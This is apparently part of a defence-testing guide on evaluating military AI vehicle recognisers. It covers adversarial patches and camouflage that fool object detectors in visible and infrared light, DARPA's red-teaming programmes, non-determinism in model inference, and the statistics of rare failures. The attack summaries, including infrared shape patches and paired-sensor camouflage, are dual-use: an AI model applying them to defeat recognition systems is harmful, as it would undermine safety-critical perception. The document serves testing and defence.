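Testers cannot pick one kind of light as the worst case, because some attacks weakened in dim light and others in bright light. In the evening, YOLOv5 missed only 7.6 per cent of the camouflaged cars, perhaps because the camera could no longer pick up the fine pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 30 printed patches in 540 photographs, found that attacks weakened as the light became brighter. They also weakened with distance, and the detector's average precision recovered from 60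 to 85 per cent as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

Other printed attacks have also lost strength. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions lowered it only to 0.90. Based on trials with real people, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that patches remain sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose and position, and that they transfer poorly between detectors. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patches in real driving scenes.

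### Heat, radar and paired sensors

A thermal camera records heat given off by a surface, so a colour pattern designed for an ordinary camera does not work on it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce such textures. Attackers can use shape instead. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) describes a patch of heat-blocking material whose outline is a sum of waves that software can adjust. When a person wore the patch, it defeated the detector more than 88 per cent of the time at distances beyond 25 metres. This is one of the strongest recent physical results, but the patch was tested on people, and a vehicle has a hot engine and exhaust to hide.

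The best evidence on military vehicles at long range comes from a digital attack on real footage. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) added a nearly invisible pattern to every frame of recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, from 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. An enemy could do this only by breaking into the camera or its data link. In daytime infrared, a pattern designed at 1.5 kilometres cut the detector's average precision by 89 per cent across the other distances. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

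The attack was much less effective on other sensors and at other times of day. Patterns designed for daytime infrared cut precision by 39 per cent at night and 29 per cent on the ordinary camera. A pattern designed for the ordinary camera cut it by only 7 per cent in daytime infrared and 2 per cent at night. Each combination of sensor and time had its own trained detector, so the change of detector may explain part of the drop in effectiveness.

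An aircraft that compares images from an ordinary camera and a thermal one is harder to fool, but an attacker can design for both. *MEC-Patch* (2026) chooses materials from a library of about 20 metals, polymers and coatings according to their colour and their emissivity, which is how readily they give off heat. Its tests use standard sets of paired pictures, including vehicles seen from drones. Outdoors, a pattern that works on both cameras at noon may not work at dusk, because dark materials warm up more in the sun than pale ones, and a surface at 47°C radiates about 48 per cent more heat than the same surface at 17°C.

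Ink hardly changes a radar echo, so the attacker would need to add metal reflectors or absorbing material to the vehicle, or change its shape. These changes would also have to work from any direction the aircraft might approach from.

### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these problems. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, looked for defences that work against broad classes of attack. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, DARPA ran GARD because existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks, and tests often used simple measures with little bearing on security.

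DARPA's GARD programme produced Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can test defences against known attacks and change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). It also extended IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Other public tools include a collection of adversarial patches called APRICOT and teaching material from Google Research, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA handed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The public tools let different teams repeat the same test, but testing against known attacks cannot replace testing against attacks adapted to the defence.

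DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team that can attack complete military systems. DARPA says that researchers usually test attacks under far more control than a battlefield allows, and that nobody has demonstrated them "in operational settings". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there was no well-developed way to assess fielded battlefield systems for vulnerability to such attacks.

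DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes the planned trials on a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and on a drone with an ordinary and a thermal camera. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, may combine physical objects with computer intrusion, and receives different amounts of information about the target in different trials. Varying the information is especially useful because it could show how much an enemy gains from capturing a copy of the system. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports a schedule of about two years in four stages.

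### How realistic is the research?

The National Academies committee doubted that much of the published work applied to the Air Force. It concluded that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against systems with normal protections, and that benchmark data sets were inadequate for simulating operational attacks. But it conceded that an attacker might develop an attack on an accessible model and then use it against the target model, and that camouflage requires no access to the model.

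Van Lier and colleagues agree that an attacker will rarely get full access, but they list ways it could happen, including an insider and captured hardware. The committee's argument is therefore stronger for a model on a guarded server than for one in an aircraft. Its doubt about benchmarks is better supported, since the experiments with real cars show that an attack designed with full knowledge of a detector can still lose much of its effect outdoors.

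### Stripes, decoys and a cardboard box

Armies also try to deceive recognisers without any optimisation. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explains that such paint makes trucks look unlike the pictures the software was trained on. This is a plausible reason for the stripes to work, but showing that they do would require counting how often drones miss striped and plain trucks in similar conditions. The stripes may also make a truck easier for a human pilot to see, and developers who obtain pictures of striped trucks can add them to the training data.

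Both sides in Ukraine have also used decoys, such as dummy launchers and vehicles. A decoy can succeed even when the recogniser relies on the right features. If five real vehicles stand among fifteen convincing dummies and the aircraft picks targets at random, three out of four attacks will hit a dummy on average. A thermal camera may expose a cold wooden copy, unless the copy contains a heater.

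Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes US Marines who hid under a cardboard box and walked past a detector. The anecdote involves only a few people and one detector, and gives no success rate. It is still a useful warning to testers, because the Marines needed neither a copy of the model nor any knowledge of machine learning.

Testers should spend most of their range time on cheap camouflage and decoys, and test optimised attacks mostly on a computer. Any enemy can use tarpaulins, mud, branches, stripes and dummies, and testers can try many of these in one day of flying. They should still test some optimised patterns on the range, because a capable enemy may have a copy of the recogniser. The design that works best on a computer may not work best outdoors, so the team should print several and try them in different placements.

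Tests of each printed pattern also need two controls of the same size, a plain sheet and a random pattern. If the plain sheet hides the vehicle nearly as well as the printed pattern, a defence against optimised patterns will help little.

### Predicting a live opponent

A team that knows the trick, vehicle and recogniser can measure the trick's effect on a test range and expect a similar effect on another day with the same light and viewing angle. Outdoor trials by Du and colleagues showed that digital results are a much poorer guide.

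A commander needs to know how often the recogniser will fail when the enemy chooses the trick. A scripted test cannot measure this, because the testers choose the tricks. Free play gives a better estimate. An opposing team gets a vehicle, a budget and a week, and tries to cross the range undetected or draw an attack onto a dummy. The testers record every attempt, including failures, and repeat the exercise with teams that have not seen the earlier tricks. If three of ten teams succeed, the commander learns what motivated soldiers can do in a week with local materials. But an army that has watched the aircraft for months, and has perhaps recovered one, may find a trick that none of the teams tried.

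## Why can the same input give different outputs, and how is the variation measured?

Suppose an opposing team on the test range covers a lorry with a tarpaulin. The vehicle recogniser misses the lorry on the aircraft's first pass and detects it on the next. The testers cannot tell from two passes whether the tarpaulin works. The light or the camera angle may have changed slightly, or the software may have given different answers to the same picture. Only the second explanation is non-determinism, in which a system gives different outputs for the same input and settings.

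Testers can separate the two explanations by saving every picture and running the recogniser on the same file again. If the score changes, something in the software or hardware is non-deterministic. If the score for each file stays the same but two nearly identical pictures get different labels, the recogniser is sensitive to small changes in its input. A testing briefing from CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, lists these as separate problems. The Department of Defense warns that sensitivity leads to "practical irreproducibility" in tests, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact numbers that reached the model.

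Training adds another kind of variation. Developers who train a recogniser twice on the same pictures usually get different parameters, because training normally starts from random values and uses the pictures in random order. If each version mislabels 5 per cent of a test set, the two may disagree on anywhere from none to 10 per cent of the pictures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, requires testers to consider this variation. But the aircraft carries only one version, which may always give the same output for the same input. Differences between training runs matter mainly when developers retrain the recogniser and want to reuse old test results.

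### Where the variation comes from

Some components make random choices by design. A language model calculates a logit yᵢ for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and converts the logits into probabilities with a version of the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If two candidates have logits of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that some route planners also make random choices. Such software normally gets its random numbers from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. The vehicle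 recogniser makes no random choices unless its developers add a defence such as randomised smoothing.

Results can differ even without random choices, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first sum, the computer rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours are added together first, and adding their total of 8 to the larger number gives 1008, which rounds up to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a neural network performs a huge number of additions. If the recogniser's threshold is 0.8, a lorry that scores 0.79999 with one order of addition and 0.80001 with another will get two different labels.

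Rounding does not explain why the order of addition would change between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a common explanation is wrong for language models. In that explanation, a graphics processor does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

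The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone in the batch, two processors share it and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch contains four rows, each processor takes whole rows and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d for each. Users can't control how busy the server is, so the same question can produce slightly different logits each time they send it.

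Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the answers diverged further. The company then rewrote the calculations so that numbers were added in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another serving system. In 50 trials of each test, that system produced between one and 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

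A recogniser with its own computer on the aircraft avoids this problem if it processes one picture at a time. The problem could return if the software cuts out every possible vehicle and classifies the cut-outs together, because the batch size would then depend on the number of possible vehicles in the picture.

Timing is likely to matter more on an aircraft. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the recogniser always processes the newest one. If it needs 90 milliseconds per picture, it processes every third one. If another program slows it to 110 milliseconds, it processes every fourth. A lorry briefly visible between two trees may appear in one sequence and not in the other. Small delays between sensors can have a similar effect when the software combines their data. Strictly speaking, the recogniser has received different inputs, but the aircraft has still behaved differently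 in the same scene.

Outputs can also change when developers move the software to a different chip. The methods that Thinking Machines and Zhao and colleagues describe give identical results only on the same hardware and software versions. Developers may also compress a model so that it fits on a drone's small computer, and the Department of Defense wants evaluators to consider the effects of doing so. Running a test a thousand times on a laboratory machine will not reveal this kind of variation, because each machine may give the same output every time.

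Some components also store information from earlier inputs. A tracker carries a vehicle's position forward from previous frames, so its output on frame 50 can depend on frame 1. A language-model agent, which uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, may keep notes from earlier sessions. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), testers then have a different system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

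### Accuracy across identical runs

Small differences between runs can add up to large differences in test scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five language models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

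They also combined the ten runs question by question. Their best possible score counts a question as correct if the model got it right in at least one run, and their worst possible score counts it as wrong if the model got it wrong in at least one run.

| Model and questions | Worst possible (%) | Median run (%) | Best possible (%) | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
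| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44 | 69 | 88 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 3 | 31.5 | 75 | 7 |

The 72-point gap for Mixtral is the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. It does not mean that one run scored 75 per cent and another 3. Models also tended to be less consistent when they wrote longer answers. When Atil and colleagues ran one of the smaller models on their own processors, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, it gave the same results every time.

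These models are now old, and much of the variation was only in the wording. GPT-4o did not produce the same text all ten times for any of the college mathematics questions, but it chose the same answer every time for half of them. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a guide for defence testers, reports that stakeholders often ask for "near deterministic behavior". She suggests repeating each prompt and scoring every response as a success or a failure. Ten different summaries of an intelligence report may all be acceptable, and the variation becomes a problem when only some of them are.

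### A repeat-run test

Testers start by recording the model file, software versions, chip, number format, temperature, seed and stored memory, and they keep all of these the same between runs. They may be unable to do this with a model that another company hosts. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), which used GPT-5 to write software tests for 43 requirements, reports that users cannot set its temperature. The average success rate stayed close to 96 per cent over three runs, which hid changes in the number of valid tests for ten of the requirements.

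The testers keep the configuration fixed and run the recogniser on each recorded scene many times. They then repeat the runs, changing one source of variation at a time.

| Source | What the testers change |
|---|---|
| Random choices | The seed |
| Batch size | The number of pictures the computer processes together |
| Timing | The load on the computer, or the delay between sensors |
| Chip | The machine, including the computer the aircraft will carry |
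| Stored information | The scenes the component processes beforehand |
| Training | The seed for training, which produces a new model |

If the scores stay constant until the testers load the computer with other work, timing is the likely cause of the variation. Sources of variation can also interact, so the last set of runs should use the version of the model that the force will field and let everything else vary as it would in flight.

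Next, the testers divide the variation into two parts. With n scenes and m runs of each, let xᵢⱼ be the result for scene i on run j, x̄ᵢ the average for that scene and x̄ the average of all the runs. Then

(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄)² = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)²

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the double sum is the within-scene variance, which measures how much results differ when the scene stays the same. The single sum is the between-scene variance, which measures how much some scenes are harder than others. If each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and pᵢ is the share of successful runs in scene i, the equation becomes

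p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Suppose the testers run the recogniser 20 times on each of 100 scenes, and it succeeds in 1,800 of the 2,000 runs. Two very different components could produce this 90 per cent success rate.

| | Every scene fails twice in 20 runs | Ten scenes always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Within-scene variance | 0.09 | 0 |
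| Between-scene variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Scenes with no failures | 0 | 90 |

If the recogniser fails on each scene only some of the time, the developers can run it three times on each picture and take the majority label. If the failures are independent, this raises the success rate from 90 per cent to 97.2 per cent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). They can also look for the source of the variation, such as an overloaded computer, and remove it.

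If the same ten scenes always fail, voting doesn't help, because all three votes will be wrong. The developers must find out what those scenes have in common. If all ten show lorries in snow, the developers can add snowy pictures to the training set, or the testers can exclude snow from the operating envelope. A test with one run per scene can't show whether the component needs voting or one of these other remedies.

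In real results, chance can make equally difficult scenes appear to differ. If every scene has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each run, then on average about 12 of the 100 scenes will have no failures in 20 runs and about four will have five or more. Those four may look harder than the rest even though they are not. Chance would produce a between-scene variance of about 0.0045, the within-scene variance divided by 20, so testers need to subtract this before concluding that some scenes are harder.

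### Single tries and consistent success

A high score on a single try can hide both kinds of failure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Each model answered every question six times.

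To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four runs drawn from the six would all be correct. If c of the six were correct, this is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83 per cent but a four-run score of only 5/15, or 33 per cent. To get the score for a family, they multiplied the scores of its four questions, so a family counts as a success only if all 16 answers are right.

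| Model | Single try (%) | Same question, four runs all right (%) | Whole family, 16 runs all right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 85.8 per cent on whole families of related questions. Repeating the same question lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points. Requiring it to answer the variants as well lowered its score by another 5.1 points, so most of its remaining errors depended on the question and not on the run. Repetition alone lowered the score of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, by 14 points.

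On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time, so a programme using such a model would need both remedies. Adding a second company's model as a check might not help, because models can share a weakness. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. These figures probably overstate the failure rate on ordinary easy questions, since the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model had already got wrong. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, which is a concern for anyone planning to use a language model to interpret drone pictures.

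### Should a programme enforce determinism?

Making a language model's output repeatable slows it down. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that keeping the order of addition fixed cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74 per cent. Their method, which adds dummy entries to each batch to keep its size constant during most of the work, handled 15 to 324 per cent more requests than the fixed-order approach. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could slow every other request in the batch, reducing throughput by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why deterministic operation is mostly limited to debugging and verification. The slowdown should be smaller for the vehicle recogniser,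 which processes pictures of one size on its own computer.

Repeatability makes faults much easier to investigate. If the aircraft strikes a civilian lorry, investigators can replay the recorded pictures and reproduce the wrong label. After the developers change the software, they can also be sure that a new label on an old picture comes from the change, not from chance.

Enforcing determinism does not make a component more accurate. Suppose random choices make a component fail 10 per cent of the time in every scene. If the developers fix the seed, each scene will get the same result on every run, and about ten scenes in 100 will fail every time. The success rate is still about 90 per cent, but a second try or a majority vote can no longer correct the errors.

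A repeatable component is also easier for an enemy to predict, because a disguise that fools one aircraft will probably fool the next in similar conditions. If the component makes random choices, the same disguise might succeed on only six passes out of ten. This protection is limited because a capable attacker can design the disguise to work across many random draws, as happened with the diffusion defence described earlier. Rounding differences provide even less protection, because they change a label only when its score is very close to the threshold.

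A programme can keep some randomness and still make its flights reproducible. The aircraft can use a new secret seed for each flight and record it, so that the enemy cannot predict the random choices but investigators can replay them. Testers would then have to try many seeds, because a component tested with only one may pass by luck, a concern that *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* raises about self-driving cars. The aircraft also has to run in the same mode in testing and in combat. If a force tests the deterministic version and then switches to a faster one, its test results no longer describe the software it is using.

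### Replays and real flights

Replaying recorded scenes is the most developed part of this work. With ten-second recordings, all 2,000 runs in the example would take less than six hours on one machine. Flying 2,000 ten-minute passes would take 333 hours, and no two would be exact repeats because the light and wind would change. A reasonable compromise is to play the recordings into the aircraft's actual computer while its other programs are running, then fly repeated passes over a few scenes to check the camera and the timing.

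Official requirements are less developed. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing sets no number of repeat runs. It also excludes generative AI, which includes the language models in which researchers have measured the most variation. The department's guidebook on developmental testing says testers should describe average and worst-case performance separately. Repeat runs help with this if testers report both the average success rate and the number of scenes that failed at least once. They can still miss rare faults, because a scene that fails an average of once in 50 runs has about a two in three chance of passing 20 in a row. Running the same 100 scenes 20 times each also provides less evidence than running 2,000 different scenes once, which affects the calculations in the next section. For agents, Richard and colleagues add that repeat trials have different implications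 when each output becomes the next input.

The studies by Atil, Thinking Machines and Kelly tested language models on civilian questions, so their figures cannot be used to predict how much a vehicle recogniser's output will vary. A programme has to measure that variation itself, on the computer it will field. If the recogniser makes no random choices and runs alone on its chip, the variation will probably be small. Most of the difference between flights will then come from the weather, the traffic and the enemy, and replaying old recordings cannot measure those effects.

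## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

A recogniser that mislabels one civilian lorry in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of labelling 100 lorries in a row correctly, so passing a test of that size is poor evidence that the error is rare. Testers can calculate how many trials they need, but the failure rates people want in a weapon usually require far more live trials than a programme can afford.

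### A run without failures

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need n large enough that a component with a failure rate of p or more would get through at most 5 per cent of the time:

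(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in a thousand trials, a test needs 2,995 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials is close to 3/p. Testers who decide beforehand to tolerate one failure need nearly 60 per cent more trials.

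| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

At ten flights a day, 2,995 trials take ten months and 29,956 take more than eight years.

To have a good chance of passing, a component also has to be much better than the requirement. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials meets a requirement of no more than one failure in 1,000, but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

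### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to software such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a required failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

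They also examined whether developers could avoid this problem by fixing each bug they find and using the falling failure rate to predict how often the final version will fail. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

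In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, so the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

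Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025. Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe. A force deciding whether to issue the vehicle recogniser faces the same question. It could collect thousands of trials quickly by issuing the recogniser to every squadron, but each trial would then be a real attack.

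### Live shots in real programmes

The US Air Force's Small Diameter Bomb II has a seeker that classifies vehicles as wheeled or tracked. According to DOT&E's *SDB II* for fiscal 2019, the Air Force dropped 59 of these bombs in the first phase of operational testing, with 45 successes, 9 failures and 5 drops that did not qualify as tests. If the 54 scored drops were independent and equally likely to fail, the true failure rate could be as high as 27 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Three of the failures involved the seeker or its algorithms, and the others came from faults such as a broken gyroscope and cryptographic software. DOT&E's report a year earlier recorded successful attacks with the right vehicle class on 19 of 22 guided test flights. Even 22 successes out of 22 would only have shown, at the same confidence level, that the failure rate was below 13 per cent.

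The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) uses its own sensors to find and identify a ship. DOT&E recorded eight missiles flown in fiscal 2018 and four more in fiscal 2019. The Navy flew five missiles of the next version in fiscal 2024, four of them in one salvo, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*. The newest of these weapons is the AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks air-defence radars. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reports four attempted shots so far, including three in fiscal 2025, of which one succeeded.

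The table's last column gives the lowest failure rate that each programme could have ruled out with 95 per cent confidence if all its shots had been independent and successful.

| Weapon and period | Live weapons released | Lowest rate ruled out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb II, all tests to May 2019 | 129 | 2.3 |
| Small Diameter Bomb II, first operational phase | 59 | 5.0 |
| LRASM 1.0, fiscal 2018 and 2019 | 12 | 22 |
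| LRASM 1.1, fiscal 2024 | 5 | 45 |
| AARGM-ER, to the end of fiscal 2025 | 4 | 53 |

A weapon with a learned component would probably get no more live shots than these, and money is only one of the constraints. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E recorded two successful operational tests of the Small Diameter Bomb II from one type of aircraft and none from another. It attributed delays to range availability, mission planning and software compatibility.

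### Repeated runs are worth less than new ones

Replaying recordings produces many more trials, but runs of the same scene tend to agree, so they are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same scene. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenes, and 1 if they always agree. It is the between-scene share of the total variance described in the previous section.

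With n scenes and m runs of each, every result is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the test is worth only

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 100 scenes run 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 2,000/10.5, or about 190. If none of the runs fails, the testers can claim a failure rate below roughly 1.6 per cent, whereas 2,000 independent trials would have supported 0.15 per cent. More repeats hardly help. Even a million runs of each scene would be worth no more than 100/0.5 = 200 trials.

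If no trial fails, testers can't estimate ρ from the pass-or-fail results because those results don't vary. They can estimate it from an earlier version that did fail or, more safely, count each scene as one trial.

The same caution applies to the seeker of the Small Diameter Bomb II. Testers carried it under aircraft in 20 rounds of flights and collected more than 2,260 runs at targets. If the correlation between runs in the same round was only 0.1, those runs gave about as much information as 185 independent trials. Different scenes can also be correlated if testers filmed them on the same range with the same few lorries.

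### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The limit from a failure-free test applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the trials and the component fails in it at rate pᵢ, the test measures

p = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

An enemy can change how often the recogniser faces each condition. Suppose 60 of the 2,995 trials took place in snow and the recogniser passed them all. The overall failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but the snow trials show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 5 per cent. If the enemy moves only when it snows, the 5 per cent limit is the relevant one.

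Deliberate disguise can be much worse. Suppose a certain pattern of tarpaulin always defeats the recogniser, and one vehicle in 10,000 happens to carry it. The recogniser would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 trials. If the enemy then noticed and covered every vehicle that way, the failure rate would rise from 0.01 to 100 per cent.

Testers can set a separate limit for each condition they can name, but this takes more trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent for each of the 40 combinations of air and viewing direction would take at least 40 × 299 = 11,960 trials. Free play against opposing teams covers tricks the testers have not thought of, but each team counts as roughly one trial. If none of ten teams fooled the recogniser, the testers could say only that fewer than 26 per cent of similar teams would succeed.

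### Simulation with a few live checks

DOT&E accepts that forces cannot test every combat scenario live. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls this "simply not feasible" and recommends simulation, with statistical comparisons between its predictions and physical tests. The difficulty is how much a few comparisons can prove. A live failure must fall into one of two groups: those the simulator predicts and those it misses. Therefore

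live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of live failures that the simulator misses

Suppose 100,000 simulated runs give a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and the simulator correctly predicts the results of 50 live shots. Failures that the simulator does not predict could still occur in as many as 5.8 per cent of live shots, so the testers can claim only that the live failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Lowering the 5.8 per cent limit to 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 correctly predicted live shots, and simulation was supposed to make that many unnecessary.

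Programmes deal with this by assuming that a simulator which matches reality where they checked it also matches elsewhere. That assumption is safer for motion than for what a sensor detects. DOT&E considered the Small Diameter Bomb II simulation adequate for the motion in flights so far, but it had no data on how modern small boats appear to the seeker.

The LRASM programme had a similar gap. DOT&E reported that the live missiles flew in benign conditions, while simulation covered more realistic ones. In 2020 it reported that the simulation needed to judge the first version had not been fully accredited, although the Air Force and the Navy already had that version in service. DOT&E also reported that the Navy flew missiles in 2022 partly to collect data for checking the simulation. Changing threats make the assumption harder to maintain. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* warns that adversaries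 develop threats faster than the missile defence programme develops test targets and threat models.

### Combining tests of different fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a test resembles real use. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates different levels of fidelity with a drone system that detects people and vehicles. The tests used original and blurred video, a cheap drone and one with a better camera, and both video-game scenes and footage from a war.

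One way to combine such results is to run the simulator on every live scene as well as on a much larger set:

estimate = live failure rate + (simulated rate on all scenes − simulated rate on the live scenes)

If the simulator predicts failure in 4 per cent of all scenes but only 2 per cent of those flown live, the live scenes were probably easier than average, and the testers add 2 percentage points to the live failure rate. If they scale this correction optimally, n live trials become as informative as about n/(1 − r²) trials without it, where r is the correlation between live and simulated results on the same scenes. Fifty live trials are then as informative as about 263 if r = 0.9, but only about 67 if r = 0.5.

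The saving depends on r, which the testers have to measure on failures. Fifty live trials of a good recogniser may contain no failures, and then the testers can't tell whether the simulator fails on the same scenes as the aircraft. Seif and colleagues note that engineers in fields such as materials design already combine models in this general way, but that the methods still need adapting to machine learning.

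### Testing where failures are likely

In importance sampling, testers choose difficult scenes more often than they occur in use, then give the results from those scenes less weight to compensate. If a scene x occurs with probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in the test, its result gets the weight P(x)/Q(x).

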